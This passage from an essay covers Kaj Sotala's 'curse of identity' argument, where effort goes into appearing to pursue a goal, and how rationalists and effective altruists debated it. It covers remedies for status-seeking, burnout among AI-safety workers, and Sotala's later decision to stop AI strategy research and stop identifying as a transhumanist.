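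If the results of Gollwitzer and colleagues hold up, they support the last step of Sotala's argument, that effort can go into appearing to pursue a goal at the expense of the goal itself. They don't test his premises about how the mind evolved. They also don't show that people do this unknowingly, because nobody asked the students whether they had noticed. The explanations that Sotala and his readers discussed don't fully fit the results either. Admiration seems unnecessary, since the experimenters only read or listened to the intentions and didn't praise anyone. But a private self-image can't be the whole explanation, because writing the intention down would then have been enough to produce the effect.

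The paper ends with some untested ideas for committed people who want to avoid the effect. They might announce an intention with a definite standard or frequency, so that others can check whether they carried it out. They might also plan when to act, in the form "if X happens, I will do Y". Both would make it harder to enjoy the identity without doing the work.

Dominick and Cole (2020), in *Goals as identities*, note that people who think of their goals as identities are more likely to act in line with them. But people who eat well have good reason to think of themselves as healthy eaters, so this correlation could arise even if the identity had no effect on how they eat.

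### Giving an identity up

Graham's advice is also hard to follow. Hazard read the essay in high school and resolved never to identify as anything. Hazard avoided labels, but still depended almost entirely on being funny and unflappable to be liked, and would have been terrified to try being any other way. Hazard therefore suggests rereading the essay with "identity" replaced by "main strategy to meet one's needs". A preacher of 40 years whose friends all belong to the church can't calmly consider whether the church is wrong, because so much of the preacher's life depends on it.

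Sotala responded by quoting a similar argument from Ruby, a LessWrong contributor. A rejected manuscript devastates someone who is only a writer, but merely disappoints a writer who is also a successful musician. On this view, people cling to an identity when they have no other way to get what it provides, so they should find another way before they try to let go. This implies that having several identities may be safer than having very few, which is nearly the opposite of Graham's advice.

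By then Sotala had tried to change his own. Sotala (2017), in *How I found & fixed a major cause of my depression and anxiety*, uses a model from the self-help author Steve Andreas, in which a self-concept such as "kind" consists of memories that serve as examples. In a healthy self-concept, memories of being unkind act as caveats. In an unhealthy one they stay separate, so that a person feels good while attending to the examples and worthless when their attention swings to the rest. Such a person needs constant reassurance from outside. Sotala traced his own trouble to memories of being selfish at about seven, and tried to join them up with his memories of behaving well. (A reader was alarmed to find that the book belongs to neuro-linguistic programming, which Sotala too had taken for debunked pseudoscience until he read some of it.)

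The post gives a new account of Sotala's burnout at university. He had long felt unworthy and had excelled only at school, so he tried to feel better by studying hard. This is a version of the self-image explanation, except that he was trying to disprove a bad image of himself rather than protect a good one. It would explain why he kept going while the plan was visibly failing, since no number of courses could have settled whether he was worthy. He still acknowledges the other motive, writing that his efforts to save the world had involved a wish for respect or status as well as guilt.

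The new account also explains the "freelancer's curse" better than signalling did. Sotala had often been unable to work at home because he kept wanting to escape whatever he was doing. He now thought he had been trying to get away from himself. After the change, he could work at home consistently.

In the LessWrong comments on the post, someone suggested that keeping one's identity small might be better than building up a collection of good ones. The reply is almost certainly Sotala's, since its writer mentions one of his earlier points as their own. The writer argued that identities drive motivation, so people with a very small one might have little reason to do anything. Being "not the kind of person who has a strong identity" is also an identity, the writer added, but one that only gives people things to avoid. The writer had long suspected that this was connected with how often rationalists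 fail to do what they mean to do. The commenter answered that someone who succeeded in having no identity wouldn't mind doing nothing. The writer replied that this would take an expert meditator more or less living in a monastery, and the commenter said that this was not far from the truth.

The suspicion about rationalists is unconfirmed, since people who struggle to act may be the ones most drawn to essays about identity. But Sotala's own experience somewhat supports the general point. Sotala (2018), in *18-month follow-up on my self-concept work*, reports that the shame had gone, and with it the need to prove he was a good person. He then discovered he had been doing things "optimized for looking good in the eyes of people that I admired", some of which had never made much sense to him. Without the old motive, he lost interest in them and, for a while, in most other things. An initial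 burst of energy for work ran out, and he found it hard to take pleasure in anything. It took him more than a year to start feeling consistently motivated again, by things he thought worth doing for their own sake.

Sotala warns that he had also taken up other practices in the meantime, including meditation, and that he doesn't remember well how he used to feel. In a note added in 2022, he wrote that the change was real but that deeper causes of his depression and anxiety had remained.

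## How effective altruists and AI-safety workers have used the idea

Under each post, LessWrong lists the later posts and comments that link to it. In August 2026, the list under *The curse of identity* had 12 posts and 21 comments. Twenty-four of these 33 entries date from before 2014, and the newest is a comment from August 2024. None has the label that LessWrong puts on links from the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. The direct uptake looks modest, though people can use an idea without linking to its source.

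Two of the posts on the list came from people who wanted to do good on a large scale. What they share with Sotala is his warning about guilt rather than his argument about prestige. *What causes burnout* appeared in December 2011, less than six weeks after his post. Its author was trying to balance personal happiness with saving the world, and feared that a change of career might lead to burnout and make them less useful. They listed three causes that other people had described: going through the motions of a religion one doesn't believe in, pursuing altruism too exclusively, and training oneself to feel guilty whenever one relaxes, as Sotala had done at university. A startup founder in the middle of a third burnout replied that they had trained themselves in the same way, and added, "I have to do something about this." (Another reader enjoyed the irony.)

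*How I am productive* (Wildeford, 2013), which Wildeford later reworked for the EA Forum, describes a system of calendars, to-do lists and 25-minute stretches of work. Wildeford warns that training yourself to feel guilty about not working is one of the most dangerous things you can do, but also advises thinking of yourself as an important person who does important things and, if you can't manage that, switching to goals that would make you feel important. Sotala's argument counts against this advice, because someone who picks goals by how important they feel could easily end up in a role whose work they dislike, such as a party spokesman who hates using the telephone.

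Salamon engaged with the argument itself more than anyone else working on AI risk, and her reply includes some of the remedies below. Most of the other remedies come from the comments on Sotala's post, where PJ Eby complained that nobody was asking how to fix the problem.

### Putting the wish for status to work

Wei Dai thought that brains are bad at pursuing prestige and suspected, without much evidence, that fighting the wish for it would end badly. Wei Dai proposed consciously aiming for prestige, saving the world and leisure all at once. A commenter whom a reply calls Anna, presumably Salamon, supported this with an analogy she credited to Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute. A capitalist country with a 10% tax rate collects more in the long run than a communist one that claims 100%, because people produce more when they expect to benefit. Likewise, people who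 let themselves pursue some status will work harder and become more capable, and they can use some of that capability to save the world.

She added that this works only if the brain expects effort to bring happiness and recognition in the long run. People therefore have to earn their status by working hard and keeping their promises, and give up whatever merely makes them feel good about themselves today. Even then, the analogy is imperfect, because a government can spend its revenue on anything, while years of prestigious mathematics help a cause only if it needs mathematics.

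Two anecdotes from the thread suggest that trying not to want status makes things worse. One commenter had seen somebody make themselves thoroughly undesirable so that signalling would be futile. That person became stressed and resentful, and acted more from self-image than before. The same commenter hoped that people could help their own status-seeking grow from an addict's kind into a strategist's, and would rather have Napoleon as an ally than a drug addict. Another reader decided early in life that seeking status was evil, and became terribly passive. They dropped any activity that might raise their status unless they could find a convincing reason why it was good. They admitted that passivity had also protected them from being judged.

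Several people thought the bargain conceded too much. A commenter others called Will compared it to dealing with the devil. He argued that people's selfish motives overpower their desire for justice about as much as a superhuman intelligence would overpower a human one, so it is reckless to give those motives access to the few parts of the mind people trust. He allowed that the bargain might work, but thought it safer to be cautious. Another person said that people who try to channel their status-seeking are only making rules for themselves, and that their subconscious will find loopholes.

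A third critic argued that indulging the wish for status strengthens it, as with most appetites, so it is better to avoid whatever triggers it. The critic noted that leading a political party is very likely to do so. This contradicts Vassar's analogy on a point of fact, since the tax rate would have to keep falling as the appetite grew. Nobody in the thread gave evidence for either view.

Sotala still wanted to take status into account, but without mistaking the best way to gain it for the best way to reach his other goals. If he could see the difference, he might accept a path with somewhat less status that achieved much more. He doubted that being aware of the problem would be enough to keep him from making that mistake again.

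### Checking what the work achieves

Salamon recommends asking of any goal, "What's the positive consequence?" She regards this as equivalent to asking what evidence supports a belief. Before installing Linux, the free operating system, a supporter of free software should ask what that will achieve. She knew that people can dodge the question by answering "I'll be a free software supporter!" Yudkowsky asked the same question about the Occupy Wall Street marches, and asked whether anyone could remember hearing an answer.

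People who want admiration can usually find a respectable reason for what they do. Sotala, for example, could have said that taking twice as many courses would make him useful twice as soon.

Salamon also wanted people to create urges for goals that lacked them. One way is to start a work session by naming one accomplishment and picturing its results until you want it to happen, instead of just wanting to log the hours. Another, which she took from Andrew Critch, is to reward yourself with a sweet or a pumped fist whenever you notice that you want to do something you would like to want to do. One reader had been trying something similar for a few months, sitting down and eating good food after useful work, but standing or exercising while reading for pleasure. The reader studied more, but found that penalties had a much stronger effect than rewards. That is a little worrying, because Sotala's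 guilt had also worked well until he burned out.

Choosing work by comparative advantage goes further than Salamon's question, because it compares one useful activity with another. Sotala used this remedy on himself when he gave up prestigious mathematics for easier courses. He explained that if being a big fish in a small pond earned him money, he could use it to hire big fish in big ponds. A commenter pointed out that a purely selfish person would say the same, since money serves any purpose. But the remedy requires only an honest comparison of results, not proof of good motives.

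Another commenter recommended comparative advantage as a way to gain prestige. In college they thought they were great at programming and would never have considered a career involving philosophy. They later concluded that they were terrible at philosophy but so was everyone else, so their advantage might be greater there. They also advised looking for promising fields that other prestige seekers hadn't yet crowded, and double-checking any plan for the kind of self-sabotage Sotala had described.

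One reader asked Sotala what to do if you want to work on the Singularity but are afraid of falling into the trap he described. He advised spending more time working out whether your actions make sense, and using the steps in an earlier LessWrong post, *Humans are not automatically strategic*, to find your comparative advantage. He also advised aligning your wish for status with something beneficial, because anyone on a lifelong quest will need all the motivation they can get. This advice is sensible, but Sotala had just explained how someone can spend years on a cause without checking whether their actions make sense.

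### Communities that reward useful work

Wanting the admiration of the people around you does little harm if they admire what is useful. One of Sotala's commenters proposed trying to impress an imaginary historian from the far future who knows everything and is completely rational. Another doubted that an imaginary person would satisfy human instincts, and recommended finding rational people to spend time with.

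Effective altruists have debated a related question, whom to reward, without citing Sotala's post. One person on the EA Forum observed that frugality used to be a hard-to-fake signal of altruism but no longer worked. Another agreed that the movement needed new signals, such as veganism, and wanted organisations to look for altruism when hiring and to avoid funding anyone who mainly sought power or prestige.

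Someone training to do research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, replied in frustration that this described them. They had left a job as a web developer and gone back to university because they wanted to earn honour, glory and status by making the world much better. They argued that wanting status is normal, and that a test such as veganism selects people who accept a particular moral framework while turning away ambitious people who could help.

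Critics answered that someone who mainly wants status will spend less time on help that nobody notices. When they asked about funding, the trainee conceded that selfishness could be a problem. The trainee would be reluctant to tell a funder not to support them, and probably wouldn't turn down money even if another project would make better use of it. One commenter thought that most people would be just as reluctant, and that those who disapprove of selfishness would invent reasons why their own organisation was very important. If so, screening out people who admit to wanting status would leave the movement with people who want it without knowing it, which is closer to what worried Sotala.

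The trainee's history also shows how a community's approval can do good. They had given 10% of their income to effective charities, initially because they believed effective altruists would not accept them otherwise. Giving was painful at first, but later they were proud of it. Donations are easy to count, but most useful work is harder to recognise. The Pirate Party, for example, presumably meant to reward useful work when it honoured Sotala for his activity.

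One commenter on the LessWrong post *Saving the world sucks* argues that effective altruists and rationalists generally reward helpful behaviour too little, and particularly need to offer more emotional support. The commenter was grateful for the community's help with their career, but had felt unsupported personally.

### Burnout and Sotala's later career

In *My Model of EA Burnout* (January 2023), Strohl argues that effective altruists usually burn out because they spend too long serving the values they think they should have and neglect the ones they actually have. This too parallels Sotala's idea rather than applying it. The post isn't listed among the posts that link to Sotala's, and Strohl opens it by saying that somebody else has probably said most of this.

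Strohl imagines a person with eleven values, including novelty, beauty, comfort and the wellbeing of others. This person learns that a nuclear war, a pandemic or AI might kill everyone, becomes frightened, and adopts a new list of values with impact at the top. Only the wellbeing of others and a long life for oneself appear on both lists. The person changes career, friends and hobbies to match the new list, and gives up designing computer games, which satisfied several of the old values but won't save the world. Because the new life does little for most of the values that motivate them, they gradually become unable to do much at all, even alone or with friends.

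The person Strohl describes pursues the intended goal until they run out of energy, unlike someone under Sotala's curse. Even so, Strohl's advice to build a life in which the real you can thrive, and to put the excess into impact, is close to Vassar's low tax rate.

A programmer who replied to Strohl's post thought that most effective altruists come from an elite culture that admires important work and the people who visibly do it. When the programmer planned to leave a well-paid job after the birth of a child, colleagues were puzzled and didn't believe it would happen. On this view, effective altruists put the movement first because the people around them treat careers that way, not necessarily because they are mistaken about their values. Strohl was very sceptical, and thought that just doing what people do tends to involve a failure of introspection.

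Another commenter described roughly twenty conversations over five years, mostly with established effective altruists. Many had lost at least a year to burnout, and nobody said it wasn't a problem. But these people weren't a random sample, and someone else in the discussion had often heard social workers complain of burnout too.

Sotala's later career fits Strohl's model better than it fits his own. In *Why I no longer identify as transhumanist*, an essay from February 2024, he writes that he spent several years trying to do research on AI strategy but didn't enjoy it much or feel very good at it. He also found it depressing to think all day about how AI might destroy everything he cared about. Eventually he decided to stop until he felt better, and the decision alone made him feel better. His publications show that he did real work on AI risk. But he had already told a commenter in 2011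 that a large part of comparative advantage is being so interested in something that you don't have to grit your teeth, and by that standard he was in the wrong job.

The essay mainly explains why Sotala stopped identifying as a transhumanist. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, and Sotala had hoped that nanotechnology would bring abundance, medicine would cure ageing and AI would solve the remaining problems. He thinks this hope had also held off some of his anxiety and depression. But progress seemed slow, and he could contribute little to it. Therapy and attention to his present circumstances helped him more than waiting for AI, which by then seemed to him more likely to lead to a bad future than a good one.

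Sotala quotes a passage he wrote in 2009, two years before *The curse of identity*, that describes something like the curse. New transhumanists spend years reading and debating on mailing lists, until they realise that discussions won't bring the technologies about. Some then drop the label. Others start doing research or reaching a wider public, or see how much work that would be and stop trying. He didn't think the early enthusiasm was wasted, because it could motivate people long after they had left the lists.

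On LessWrong, a commenter agreed that Sotala was probably right to stop working on AI alignment, but saw a dangerous pattern in which people who give up such work start rebuilding their beliefs around whatever helps their mental health, then announce the change in a way that may influence others. Sotala replied that it would have felt more like rationalisation to stop contributing and keep the label. He still thought that many transhumanist ideals were good and that AI was clearly the most important thing in the near future, but he wanted his identity to reflect what he was and did. He also liked that museums existed, but didn't identify as a museum person because he only visited one occasionally.
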